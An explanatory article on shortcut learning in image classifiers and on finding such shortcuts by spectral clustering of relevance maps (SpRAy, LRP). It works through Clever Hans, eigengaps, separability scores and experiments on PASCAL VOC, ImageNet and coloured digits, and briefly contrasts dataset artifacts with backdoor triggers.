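# Finding and correcting shortcuts by clustering relevance maps

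## Shortcut learning and relevance maps

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Developers train a neural network to do this by giving it many labelled examples and adjusting its internal weights until its answers match the labels. The rule it learns may differ from the one they intended. For instance, if most pictures of one class carry a photographer's watermark, the network can score well by detecting the watermark.

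A *shortcut* is a prediction strategy that works on the available data because of an accidental correlation and fails when the correlation breaks. The feature it relies on, such as a watermark, a border or a colour cast, is an *artifact*. A model that gives right answers by using a shortcut is a *Clever Hans predictor*. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), a method of searching for shortcuts by clustering explanations of many predictions. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) proposed Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), a family of methods for making a trained model insensitive to an artifact once someone has found it.

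### The horse

Clever Hans was a horse that Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s. Hans appeared to add, read and keep track of the calendar, and answered by tapping a hoof. In 1904, a commission of thirteen people found no trickery and passed the case to the psychologist Oskar Pfungst.

In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did. When the task was to read a number from a card, Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody did. For addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so that no human knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the experimenters knew the sum.

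Tests with large blinders then showed that Hans relied on seeing the questioner. He answered correctly in 89% of trials when he could see the questioner and in 6% when he could not. Questioners leaned forward slightly, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right count, they unknowingly jerked their heads up slightly, and he stopped.

An earlier set of blinders had been too small. In 39 of 108 trials with them, Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had seen the questioner, and Hans answered correctly in 72% of those 39. Von Osten counted such trials as ones in which the horse could not see, which made it seem that Hans needed no visual signal. Similarly, if a test removes a cue only partly, a classifier that depends on the cue may appear not to.

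### Why an ordinary test set misses a shortcut

Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on a test set of labelled images kept out of training. They normally create the training and test sets by splitting one collection at random, so both follow the same statistical distribution. This method detects when a network has merely memorised its training images, but it does not detect shortcuts, because an accidental correlation in the collection ends up in both sets.

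Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate shortcut learning with a toy problem. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but when the shapes appeared elsewhere its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned the positions. At least three rules fit the original data: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Because all three work on data from the same source, telling them apart requires a test set that differs systematically from the training data, such as one that varies the position or size but keeps the shape. Larger datasets do not reliably solve the problem, because systematic biases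 persist in them.

Medical models also learn shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and relied heavily on that hospital's pneumonia rate for its predictions. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a study of clinical speech datasets, cites work by Haynes and colleagues in which covering the lungs in chest X-rays did not change how well certain models classified COVID-19.

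Why a network should settle on the shortcut when the proper features are also in the image is a separate matter. According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), the training objective rewards correct labels and contains nothing about how to reach them. Networks then tend towards whatever is easier to learn, or less noisy, and that is often the artifact. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world, such as water behind waterbirds, from those that the collection of data creates, such as a photographer's signature on the pictures of one class only. Which features count as spurious depends on the task. A person who wants to classify habitats has every reason to use the water, so the data alone cannot settle the question and someone has to judge. (Many papers call the artifact a "confounder". In causal statistics that word means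 a common cause of two variables, and the survey recommends keeping it for that.)

### A worked example

An example dataset has 1,000 images, 500 each of class A and class B, with a watermark on 2% of the A images and 98% of the B images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) uses these proportions in several of its datasets. A *group* is all samples that share both a class and the presence or absence of the artifact, here the watermark, so the example has four groups. A model could use only the watermark, predicting B when it is present and A when it is absent.

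| Group | Images | Model's answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, no watermark | 490 | A | 100% |
| A, watermark | 10 | B | 0% |
| B, no watermark | 10 | A | 0% |
| B, watermark | 490 | B | 100% |

The model gets 980 of 1,000 images right, an overall accuracy of 98%. *Average group accuracy* is the mean of the groups' accuracies, here (100 + 0 + 0 + 100) / 4 = 50%, the same as tossing a coin. *Worst group accuracy* is the lowest of the four, 0%. Robustness researchers commonly use worst group accuracy. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes it as an indication of how a method performs when the hardest subgroup dominates the test data.

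Overall accuracy can even be higher for the worse model. A model that ignored the watermark and classified 95% of every group correctly would score 95% overall, three points below the shortcut model, so a developer who chose by overall accuracy would keep the shortcut. Small samples add to the problem. Delzer and Bender used 800 images for training and 200 for validation, the set on which developers compare versions of a model. Each small group therefore has only eight training images, which a network can memorise, and two validation images. On the validation set, a perfect model beats the pure shortcut by four images, or two percentage points, and a single image changes a small group's accuracy by fifty percentage points.

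Group accuracies expose the problem, but computing them requires labels that show which images carry the artifact. No such labels exist for an artifact that nobody has noticed.

### Relevance maps

One way to find an unknown artifact is to look at what individual predictions are based on. A *relevance map* scores each input pixel, or each hidden unit of the network, by how much it contributed to one prediction. Pixel scores are usually shown as a heatmap over the image. Delzer and Bender trained a network to recognise smiling faces after adding watermarks that were mostly bold on smiling faces and mostly faint on the others. In their heatmaps, a bold watermark shows up as strong evidence for "smiling". On one unsmiling face, the mouth correctly counts towards "not smiling", but the bold watermark counts towards "smiling".

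Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced the method that SpRAy uses to compute these maps. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the way a network produces its output. Each neuron *j* adds up contributions from the neurons in the layer before it. The contribution from neuron *i* is $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$, the activation of *i* times the weight of the connection. LRP takes the final score $f(x)$ for the class in question as the relevance of the output neuron and passes it backward, one layer at a time:

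$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

The fraction is the share of neuron *j*'s input that came from neuron *i*. If *j* has a relevance of 6 and received contributions of 3, 2 and −1, which sum to 4, its three inputs get 4.5, 3 and −1.5. Those add up to 6 again. A neuron usually feeds several others, and the outer sum collects what comes back from all of them. Since each step only divides up what it receives, the total stays the same through every layer down to the pixels *p*:

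$$\sum_p R_p = \dots = \sum_i R_i = \sum_j R_j = f(x)$$

Positive relevance is evidence for the class and negative relevance is evidence against it.

In practice the conservation is approximate. In the basic rule of Bach and colleagues, the bias, a constant that neurons add to their input, absorbs part of the relevance, as does a small term that keeps the denominator away from zero. Conservation also doesn't guarantee a sensible map. Bach and colleagues give a rule that preserves the total exactly but assigns every input the same sign as the prediction, so no pixel can count against the answer. LRP is therefore better understood as a set of constraints that several rules satisfy. Anders and colleagues, for example, use one rule near the output, another in the middle layers and a third near the pixels.

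The backward pass can also stop at a hidden layer, which gives a relevance map with one score per hidden unit. The scores still sum to roughly $f(x)$. Such maps help when two features occupy the same pixels. For example, a colour cast and a background texture may both cover the whole image, so a heatmap cannot show which of them mattered. Deeper layers often represent the two features in different channels (sets of units that respond to the same pattern), so each gets its own relevance scores. A list of scores for hidden units is hard for a person to interpret, but a clustering algorithm can use it as easily as pixel scores.

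### Why single maps are not enough

Reading heatmaps one at a time is slow, and Lapuschkin and colleagues say it does not scale. ImageNet, a standard dataset on which Anders and colleagues tested their methods, has 1,000 classes and more than a million images. Someone would have to look at thousands of maps and notice a pattern they were not expecting.

A small sample of reasonable-looking relevance maps is weak evidence that a model is free of shortcuts, because many images do not contain the artifact, and their maps can look reasonable even if the model uses the shortcut on other images. In a well-known case, about one-fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag, so a modest sample would probably include some tagged images. But if an artifact occurs in one image in fifty, a random sample of twenty maps will miss it about two times in three.

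### Artifacts and backdoors

Security researchers study a related problem called a *backdoor*. An attacker plants a hidden trigger in the training data and alters the labels so that the trained model gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever the trigger appears. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* treats such triggers as deliberate shortcuts. Anders and colleagues distinguish backdoors from other shortcuts more sharply, and the distinction matters for detection.

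They made two versions of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using the same grey patch of three by three pixels. In one version, they put the patch on 25% of the aeroplane images and left the labels unchanged. This imitates an artifact, which normally gets into data unintentionally and appears alongside the true features of one or a few classes. In the other, which imitates a backdoor, they put the patch on 10% of all images and changed each label to "airplane". Only the patch supports that label on an image of a frog, so the network must learn to let it override the frog's features. The network could classify a patched aeroplane from the aeroplane itself, so the patch usually has a weaker influence on the result. This makes artifacts much harder to detect than backdoors.

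Both versions are *poisoned data*, meaning data with a deliberately added artifact. Researchers create the first version so that they know which images are affected and can check whether a method finds them.

### From suspicion to correction

The analyst first computes relevance maps for all the images of a class and clusters them, which reduces thousands of heatmaps to a few groups. Someone who knows the subject then inspects the clusters and decides whether any of them rests on an artifact. This is still only a suspicion, because LRP explains the score a model gave without measuring what the model would have done with a different image. The analyst then tests the suspicion, much as Pfungst did, by adding or removing the artifact and recording whether the predictions change. If they do, the analyst can correct the model by suppressing the artifact inside the network or by further training.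 The corrected model needs testing again, group by group where labels allow, because a correction can leave part of the shortcut in place or damage features that the model ought to use.

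## Clustering the relevance maps of one class

SpRAy groups the relevance maps of one class by similarity. If a classifier recognises some horse images by the animal and others by a watermark, the two kinds of image should have different maps and end up in different groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues call the method semi-automated because a person still has to interpret the groups.

Their main example is the class "horse" in PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes. They examined two classifiers that both did well on it. One was a pretrained neural network that they fine-tuned on PASCAL VOC. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the statistics of small image patches and applies a linear rule to the summary. Unlike the neural network, the Fisher vector classifier relied on the source tag in some of the horse photographs.

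### Why SpRAy clusters maps and not images

A source tag covers few pixels, so it barely changes how similar two photographs are. When Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered the horse photographs themselves, the photographs grouped by scene structure and colour, and the tagged ones did not stand out. In the Fisher vector classifier's relevance maps, much of the relevance sat on the tag, and two groups of tagged images separated clearly from the rest. The neural network's maps of the same photographs showed no such separation. A group of similar maps therefore points to a feature that the classifier uses, not just one that is present in the data.

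Image clusters can also suggest the wrong reason for a neural network's predictions. The photographs in the class "aeroplane" split into planes against a clear sky and planes on the ground. The relevance maps of some of the sky photographs also formed a cluster, but the relevance in these maps lay along the top and bottom borders, where preprocessing had padded the photographs to make them square. Someone who saw only the image clusters would have no reason to suspect the padding.

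### Computing the maps

The maps can come from the training or the test images of the class, and the analyst has to choose the propagation rules. Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2021), in *Software for Dataset-wide XAI*, recommend a combination of three for image networks. In the dense layers near the output, where every unit receives input from every unit of the layer before, they use the ε-rule, which is the basic LRP formula with a small stabilising term in the denominator. In the convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters all over the image, they use the γ-rule:

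$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i\,(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'}\,(w_{i'j} + \gamma w_{i'j}^+)} R_j$$

Here $w_{ij}^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, so a larger γ makes supporting evidence count more. For the neuron with a relevance of 6 and contributions of 3, 2 and −1, assuming positive activations, setting γ = 1 changes the contributions to 6, 4 and −1. The three inputs then receive 4, 2.67 and −0.67 instead of 4.5, 3 and −1.5. The total is still 6, but the positive and negative scores offset each other less. The first convolutional layer uses a separate rule, the box rule, which accounts for the lowest and highest values a pixel can have.

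For clustering, it matters most that every map in the class is computed with the same rules, since otherwise the clusters could reflect differences in the rules. The maps don't have to come from LRP. Lapuschkin and colleagues expect other explanation methods to work, and the guide to a separate implementation, Critical Data's *SpRAy (Heatmap Clustering)*, allows any heatmap. The guide advises against using SpRAy with very few images, which make the clustering unstable, or with heatmaps that are very noisy or poorly aligned from image to image.

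### Bringing the maps to a common form

A clustering algorithm compares maps entry by entry, so they all need the same dimensions. The Fisher vector classifier accepts photographs of any size, so its maps had to be resized. Lapuschkin and colleagues laid a regular grid over each map and added up the relevance in each cell (sum pooling), giving 20 × 20 = 400 numbers per map. Pooling speeds up the later steps. It also makes the comparison less sensitive to small shifts, because a tag that moves by a few pixels usually stays in the same cell.

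Reducing the relevance maps to a coarse grid loses detail, because positive and negative relevance within a cell cancel and a very small artifact shares its cell with whatever surrounds it. On PASCAL VOC this did little harm, since grids of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 50 × 50 cells gave the same qualitative results. If the images are already the same size, an analyst can skip this step, as Anders and colleagues did in the first version of their paper (2019), which applied SpRAy to ImageNet.

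The relevance scores for the colour channels can be summed or kept separate before clustering. LRP assigns a score to the red, green and blue value of each pixel, and people usually add the three scores to draw a heatmap. Summing can hide a classifier's reliance on colour. For example, if a pixel in a white digit has relevance 1 in each channel, and a pixel in a blue digit has relevance 3 in the blue channel and 0 in the others, both sums are 3. Anders and colleagues therefore kept the channels separate when they tested SpRAy on handwritten digits, after colouring a fifth of the digits in one class. Summing is reasonable for a tag or a border, which can be identified by its position and shape. It leaves a third as many numbers to compare and ignores colour differences that may be irrelevant.

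The maps may also need scaling. The relevance in a map adds up to roughly the class score, so maps with higher scores have larger values, and two maps with the same pattern can be far apart just because their scores differ. Lapuschkin and colleagues list normalisation as a possible preprocessing step. It helps when looking for different patterns, but it discards the strength of the prediction, which can be informative if the artifact makes the classifier unusually confident.

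### Measuring the distance between two maps

The simplest measure is the Euclidean distance, which squares the difference at each position *p*, adds up the squares and takes the root:

$$d(R, R') = \sqrt{\sum_p (R_p - R'_p)^2}$$

Euclidean distance treats every position in a relevance map separately. Suppose two maps each have a relevance of 1 in a single cell and zero elsewhere. If the cells differ, the distance between the maps is √2, whether the cells are neighbours or in opposite corners. This suits artifacts with a fixed position, such as a watermark that is always at the bottom left. An artifact whose position varies produces maps that are as far from one another as from the maps of clean images.

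The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to rearrange one relevance map into another, where work is the amount of relevance moved times the distance it moves. In the two-cell example it equals the distance between the cells, so a small shift gives a small difference. It requires non-negative amounts with equal totals, so an analyst has to convert signed relevance maps first. A variant, the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, compares the distances between points within one map to those within the other. Moving or rotating a whole pattern doesn't change these distances, so the measure can match a shape in any position or orientation.

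Anders and colleagues tried these alternatives on ImageNet in the first version of their paper. With the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, they found a cluster of great grey owls whose maps highlighted the face and the shape of the head, and a cluster of ring-neck snakes whose maps highlighted the head and the bright neck at varying positions and scales. But it was hard to form a definite hypothesis about the model from such clusters. The maps in a Euclidean cluster shared a region of high relevance, which a person could recognise without much knowledge of the subject, and the researchers continued with those clusters. They still regarded the Wasserstein distance as a promising way to handle shifts and changes of scale. It also takes more computing, because each pair of images requires solving an optimisation problem and an ImageNet class with 1,300 images has 844,350 pairs.

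### Building the similarity graph

Spectral clustering works on a graph in which each relevance map is a node and links join similar maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues link two maps if either is among the *k* nearest neighbours of the other:

$$s_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } j \text{ is among the } k \text{ nearest neighbours of } i, \text{ or } i \text{ among those of } j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

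The word "or" makes the relation mutual. Map *i* may be the closest neighbour of an outlying map *j* even though many other maps are closer to *i*, and the rule then links the two in both directions. Weighting the links by distance changed the results on PASCAL VOC very little.

The choice of *k* is harder to justify. Lapuschkin and colleagues set it to log *n* for *n* maps, which is about 7 for 1,300 maps with the natural logarithm. Anders and colleagues used 10 neighbours on ImageNet and 4 on the coloured digits. If *k* is too small, the graph breaks into disconnected pieces, which the algorithm returns as clusters even if they are meaningless. If *k* is too large, the graph joins small clusters to their surroundings. With *k* = 10, a map in a cluster of six has only five other maps to link to within the cluster, so at least five of its links must lead outside. This is a particular problem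 when searching for rare artifacts.

von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, on which the PASCAL VOC settings drew, recommends the nearest-neighbour graph as a first choice and log *n* as a starting point for large graphs. An alternative is to link two maps only if each is among the other's nearest neighbours. This tends to keep dense regions apart from sparse ones, which could help when an artifact produces a tight cluster of nearly identical maps beside a loose cloud of ordinary ones. But von Luxburg knew of no good rule for choosing *k* in that case, and warned that spectral clustering can be quite sensitive to the graph in general. A cluster that appears at several values of *k* deserves more trust than one that appears at a single value.

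### The graph Laplacian

The next step turns the graph into a matrix whose eigenvalues reveal how many well-separated groups it has. Let *S* be the table of similarities $s_{ij}$. The degree of a map is the sum of its similarities to all the others, $d_i = \sum_j s_{ij}$, and *D* is the matrix with these degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The normalised graph Laplacian is

$$L = I - D^{-1}S$$

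where *I* is the identity matrix. Dividing by the degrees makes each row of $D^{-1}S$ add up to 1, so its entries can serve as probabilities. Imagine a walker who moves from map to map, choosing the next one in proportion to its similarity to the present one. If the maps form separate groups, the walker rarely crosses from one to another.

For example, take six relevance maps, four with the relevance on the object and two with it on a tag. To keep the sums short, let all six be linked, with a similarity of 1 within each set, 0.1 across the sets and no similarity of a map to itself:

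$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 1 & 1 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 & 1 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 & 1 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 & 0 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.1 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

An object map has degree 3 + 0.2 = 3.2, and a tag map has degree 1 + 0.4 = 1.4. The walker crosses from an object map to a tag map with probability 0.2/3.2, or about 6%, and from a tag map to an object map with probability 0.4/1.4, or about 29%.

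An eigenvector of *L* assigns a number $u_i$ to each map such that multiplying by *L* only rescales the numbers: $Lu = \lambda u$. The factor λ is the eigenvalue, and for this matrix it satisfies

$$\lambda = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} s_{ij}(u_i - u_j)^2}{\sum_i d_i u_i^2}$$

The numerator is small when similar maps get similar numbers. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0, because all the differences are 0 when every map gets the same number. If the graph has two disconnected pieces, each piece can have its own number and the numerator is still 0, so there are two zero eigenvalues. In general, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of disconnected pieces. Real relevance maps seldom separate so completely, but groups with few links between them give eigenvalues close to 0.

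The six eigenvalues in the example are 0, 0.35, 1.31 (three times) and 1.71. The second eigenvector is 0.22 for each object map and −1 for each tag map, so its sign sorts them correctly. Its eigenvalue is the sum of the two crossing probabilities, 0.0625 + 0.2857 = 0.35. The last four eigenvectors have different values for maps in the same set. Those maps are strongly similar, so the numerator and the eigenvalue are large.

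Lapuschkin and colleagues used a symmetric version of the matrix, $L_{\text{sym}} = I - D^{-1/2} S D^{-1/2}$, which has the same eigenvalues. Each entry of its eigenvectors is multiplied by $\sqrt{d_i}$, so maps in the same cluster can get different numbers if their degrees differ. Von Luxburg prefers the eigenvectors of $I - D^{-1}S$ for that step.

The unnormalised Laplacian, $D - S$, is simpler but does worse in the example. Its eigenvalues are 0, 0.6, 2.4 and 4.2 (three times). The jumps after the second and third eigenvalues are both 1.8, so they do not show whether there are two clusters or three. This happens because the degrees are larger in the larger set, which raises its eigenvalues. Lapuschkin and colleagues chose the normalised Laplacian because it also allows eigenvalues to be compared between classes with different numbers of images.

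### Reading the eigengap

The *eigengap* is a large jump between successive eigenvalues when they are sorted from smallest to largest. If the first *k* eigenvalues are small and the next is much larger, the maps probably form *k* clusters. (This *k* is unrelated to the number of neighbours.) In the example, the jumps are 0.35, 0.96, 0, 0 and 0.40. The largest is between the second and third eigenvalues, which correctly indicates two clusters.

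The gap depends on how well the clusters separate. Changing only the similarity across the two sets gives these results:

| Similarity across sets | Eigenvalues | Largest jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 1.33 (three times), 2 | after the second |
| 0.1 | 0, 0.35, 1.31 (three times), 1.71 | after the second |
| 0.5 | 0, 0.92, 1.25 (three times), 1.33 | after the first |

In the last row, the eigengap suggests a single cluster, although each tag map is twice as similar to the other tag map as to any object map. Lapuschkin and colleagues repeated a similar demonstration from von Luxburg's tutorial, using points from four bell-shaped distributions whose centres are 2 units apart. The gap is obvious at a standard deviation of 0.2, where the first four eigenvalues are zero. It is still clear at 0.4 but gone at 0.8. A classifier may therefore be using several overlapping strategies even when there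 is no gap.

For the horse photographs, the Fisher vector classifier's maps had clear gaps after the third and fourth eigenvalues. These gaps indicate more than one cluster, but they are not enough to determine whether there are three or four. For the photographs themselves and for the neural network's maps, the largest gap came after the first eigenvalue. The researchers identified four strategies in the Fisher vector classifier: detecting a horse and rider, a tag in upright photographs, a tag in wide photographs, and the wooden hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping. The tagged images formed two clusters, probably because the tag occupies a different part of the map in each format. An analyst who assumed one cluster per artifact would have overlooked half of the tagged images.

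With dozens or hundreds of classes, nobody wants to read every spectrum by eye, and a separability score can rank the classes for inspection.

### Assigning maps to clusters

The eigengap suggests the number of clusters. To work out which maps belong together, the analyst keeps the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues and gives each map one coordinate from each eigenvector. These coordinates form the *spectral embedding*. With two eigenvectors, every object map in the example lands at (1, 0.22) and every tag map at (1, −1). The first coordinate is the same for all the maps, so it doesn't help separate them. The embedding replaces each map's hundreds or thousands of relevance scores with a few numbers that place similar maps close together.

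If the eigengap indicates *k* clusters, the natural choice is to keep *k* eigenvectors. Keeping more may help in a search for unknown artifacts, because a small cluster with several links to its surroundings may show up only in a later eigenvector. But additional eigenvectors also bring in variation within clusters, which can obscure the groups. Anders and colleagues kept 32 eigenvectors for ImageNet and 2 for the coloured digits, where they knew that there were two kinds of image. The digits formed a crescent in these two coordinates, and when the maps separated well, white and coloured digits moved towards opposite ends of it.

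Any ordinary clustering algorithm can then divide the points. The usual choice is *k-means*, which places *k* centres and moves them until each point belongs to its nearest centre and each centre is the average of its points. It is fast but needs the number of clusters in advance, and it works best with compact clusters of similar size. Von Luxburg points out that no principle favours k-means here, since almost any algorithm will find the clusters when they are well separated in the embedding.

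*Agglomerative clustering* starts with each map as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. The resulting hierarchy lets the analyst look at a coarse division and then a finer one. Anders and colleagues used it to divide the coloured-digit maps into two clusters. *DBSCAN* joins points in dense regions and leaves isolated points unassigned. The analyst doesn't have to set the number of clusters, and the method can follow a curved shape such as the crescent, so it suits a small, tight artifact cluster in a large, loose cloud. But the analyst has to decide how dense a region must be, and one threshold may not work for every cluster.

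The last option is to draw the clusters by hand on a two-dimensional plot. A person can pick out a small, oddly shaped group without first choosing a number of clusters or a density, and can check the images at its edge one by one. The labels depend on the person and the plot, so two analysts may produce different ones. Manual selection is still important in practice, because Delzer and Bender found in 2026 that automatic clustering rarely gave usable labels.

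### Looking at the clusters

A spectral embedding with more than two or three coordinates is hard to view, so analysts plot it in two dimensions with t-SNE or UMAP, which arrange the points so that neighbours stay close. t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) converts the distances from each point into probabilities that other points are its neighbours, then moves the points around the plane until the probabilities there match as closely as possible. A setting called perplexity, which Lapuschkin and colleagues set to 7, determines roughly how many neighbours are considered for each point. UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) builds a weighted neighbour graph and optimises a two-dimensional layout to preserve it. Anders and colleagues applied UMAP to the spectral embedding of each ImageNet class, and promising clusters often lay far from the other points.

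Both methods prioritise close neighbours, so readers can infer little about the relevance maps from the width of a cluster in the picture or the distance between two distant clusters. An attractive picture is also weak evidence that the clustering is right, because Lapuschkin and colleagues computed their t-SNE distances from the same similarity table that they used for spectral clustering, and a fault in that table would affect both. They treat the picture as an optional aid.

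Anders, Neumann and colleagues repeated the horse analysis in their software paper and relied mainly on t-SNE plots. The points for the class "bird" formed one even cloud. For "horse", several small groups were separate from the rest, at the bottom of the plot. The images in one drop-shaped group all had a copyright notice at the bottom. Almost all the positive relevance in their heatmaps was on the notice, and parts of the horse had negative relevance. The images in the other outlying groups also had copyright notices, and the notice was different in each group.

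The researchers suggest that the even cloud for "bird" can indicate a coherent and robust strategy, but a classifier that used the same shortcut on every bird photograph would also produce an even cloud. The outlying groups are better evidence, since a person can inspect their images to see what they have in common. It helps to look at the images first to find a shared feature, and then at the heatmaps to check whether the relevance lies on that feature or on something else the images share.

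### Software

Anders, Neumann and colleagues developed three open-source programs that cover the procedure. *Zennit* computes the relevance maps for networks written in PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks. It lets the user assign a propagation rule to each type of layer, and includes the combination of ε-, γ- and box rules as a preset. It can also temporarily rewrite parts of a network to which the rules do not apply directly. For example, it merges batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations, into a neighbouring layer. According to Zennit's *Getting started* guide, every part of the model, including the activation functions, must be a PyTorch module. A separate package, LXT, computes LRP relevance for transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

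*CoRelAy* clusters the maps. Its preprocessing, distance, similarity graph, Laplacian, embedding and clustering steps are exchangeable, so a user can replace the Euclidean distance or the neighbour rule without rewriting the rest. A sample pipeline in the software paper keeps eight eigenvectors, runs k-means with every number of clusters from 2 to 19 and adds a t-SNE picture. The program stores intermediate results and reuses them when only a later setting changes, which makes it practical to try many settings. UMAP and HDBSCAN, a relative of DBSCAN that copes with clusters of different densities, are optional extras. According to the software paper, a single machine is generally enough for the clustering, even on ImageNet.

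*ViRelAy* is a web application for inspecting the results. It shows the flat picture, with a colour for each cluster, beside a plot of the eigenvalues. When the user selects points, their images appear below, shown alone, as heatmaps, or with the heatmap over a grey copy of the image. The user can export a selection or share it as a link, so a colleague can open the same points and judge the cluster independently. ViRelAy currently supports only image data and expects each map to have the same shape as its image, so an analyst who clusters pooled or hidden-layer maps still needs the full-size pixel maps for display.

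## Searching many classes and layers, and what the search misses

Anders and colleagues replaced the visual reading of the eigengap with a *separability score* τ to rank ImageNet's 1,000 classes for inspection. The score measures how cleanly a class's relevance maps fall into clusters.

### Scoring a class

The score comes from Fisher discriminant analysis, a classical method for finding the direction along which labelled groups of points lie furthest apart relative to their spread. Here each point is a relevance map, placed by its coordinates in the spectral embedding, and the labels are the clusters. For a division into *K* clusters, the method uses two matrices:

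$$S^{(w)} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{x_i \in c_k}(x_i-\mu_k)(x_i-\mu_k)^\top \qquad S^{(b)} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}(\mu_k-\mu)(\mu_k-\mu)^\top$$

The coordinates of map *i* are $x_i$, the mean of cluster $c_k$ is $\mu_k$, and the mean of all the maps is $\mu$. The first matrix measures the scatter within clusters and the second the scatter between them. Along a direction *v*, the separability is the ratio

$$\frac{v^\top S^{(b)} v}{v^\top S^{(w)} v}$$

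Fisher discriminant analysis picks the directions that make this ratio largest, which gives a separability $R(C^K)$ for the clustering $C^K$. Since nobody knows the right number of clusters in advance, Anders and colleagues average over a set $\mathbb{K}$ of clusterings:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{K}|}\sum_{C^K \in \mathbb{K}} R(C^K)$$

Each cluster adds one term to $S^{(b)}$, whatever its size, so twenty watermarked images far from the rest can raise the score greatly. This helps in finding rare artifacts, but any tight, distant group has the same effect. For example, the class "laptop" stood out in the ImageNet ranking because it contains a large cluster of nearly identical pictures.

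### Finding the cluster behind a high score

To find out which maps cause a high τ, Anders and colleagues recomputed the score leaving out one cluster's maps at a time. The further the score fell, the more that cluster had contributed.

For example, three clusters could each contain three maps, with one coordinate per map. Cluster A has the values −0.1, 0 and 0.1, cluster B has 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and cluster C has 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1.

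| Clusters included | Scatter between | Scatter within | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 2.43 | 0.06 | 40.4 |
| B and C | 1.62 | 0.04 | 40.5 |
| A and C | 2.00 | 0.04 | 50 |
| A and B | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.5 |

The ratio drops sharply only when C is left out, so the analyst would look at the images in C first. An artifact split over two clusters, like the source tag on upright and wide horse photographs, is harder to find this way, because when one cluster is left out, the other can keep the score high.

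The cluster that contributes most may also be harmless. With 32 clusters for the class "swimming trunks", the two that contributed most contained pictures of ordinary swimming trunks. The third contained pictures of men's upper bodies, which the researchers judged to be a shortcut. The analyst therefore has to look at several clusters in each class.

### Relevance maps from hidden layers

Anders and colleagues also applied SpRAy to relevance maps from hidden layers of VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. LRP already produces these maps as it propagates relevance back to the pixels, so the analyst only has to repeat the clustering for each layer.

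For "laptop" and "mountain bike", τ was highest at the input. The suspicious clusters in these classes had simple, fixed layouts, with a laptop lid rendered from one angle in the first and a grey border with a watermark in the second. For "swimming trunks", τ peaked at an intermediate layer. The researchers concluded that more complex artifacts separate best at deeper layers.

A plausible explanation is that a border covers the same pixels in every image, so its pixel maps nearly coincide, while an upper body appears in different places and poses, so its pixel maps have little in common. Deeper layers combine pixels into larger patterns and respond similarly when a pattern moves or changes shape, which brings the maps of upper-body images closer together. But these layers also preserve less of the exact position that made the border easy to find.

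However, the detection evidence for this rule is weak, because it covers only three classes and τ describes a whole class rather than a single artifact. The two clusters that contributed most to the peak for "swimming trunks" contained no artifact, so the peak does not show which layer best separates the upper bodies. Still, the scores varied strongly between layers, which is a good reason to search more than one. A ranking based only on pixel maps could place a class low even if its artifact forms a clear cluster deeper in the network.

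### Checking the search on coloured digits

It is easiest to check whether a high τ accompanies a shortcut when the artifact is known, so Anders and colleagues used the coloured digits from the MNIST collection. For each of ten networks, they chose a different digit, tinted 20% of that digit's training images, and then tinted every validation image the same colour. A network that relied on the colour would mistake other digits for the chosen one, and its accuracy would fall far below the 98–99% the networks reached on white digits.

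The score τ was high for the digits 0, 1, 3, 6, 7 and 9 and low for 2, 4, 5 and 8. For 0, 3, 6, 7 and 9, accuracy on the tinted validation set was below 30%, and the networks tended to assign tinted images to the chosen digit. The networks for 2 and 4 had barely learned the colour, if at all, so a low score was appropriate.

The score τ clearly missed the shortcut for the digit 8. It was close to zero, even though that digit's network assigned many tinted images to the class "8".

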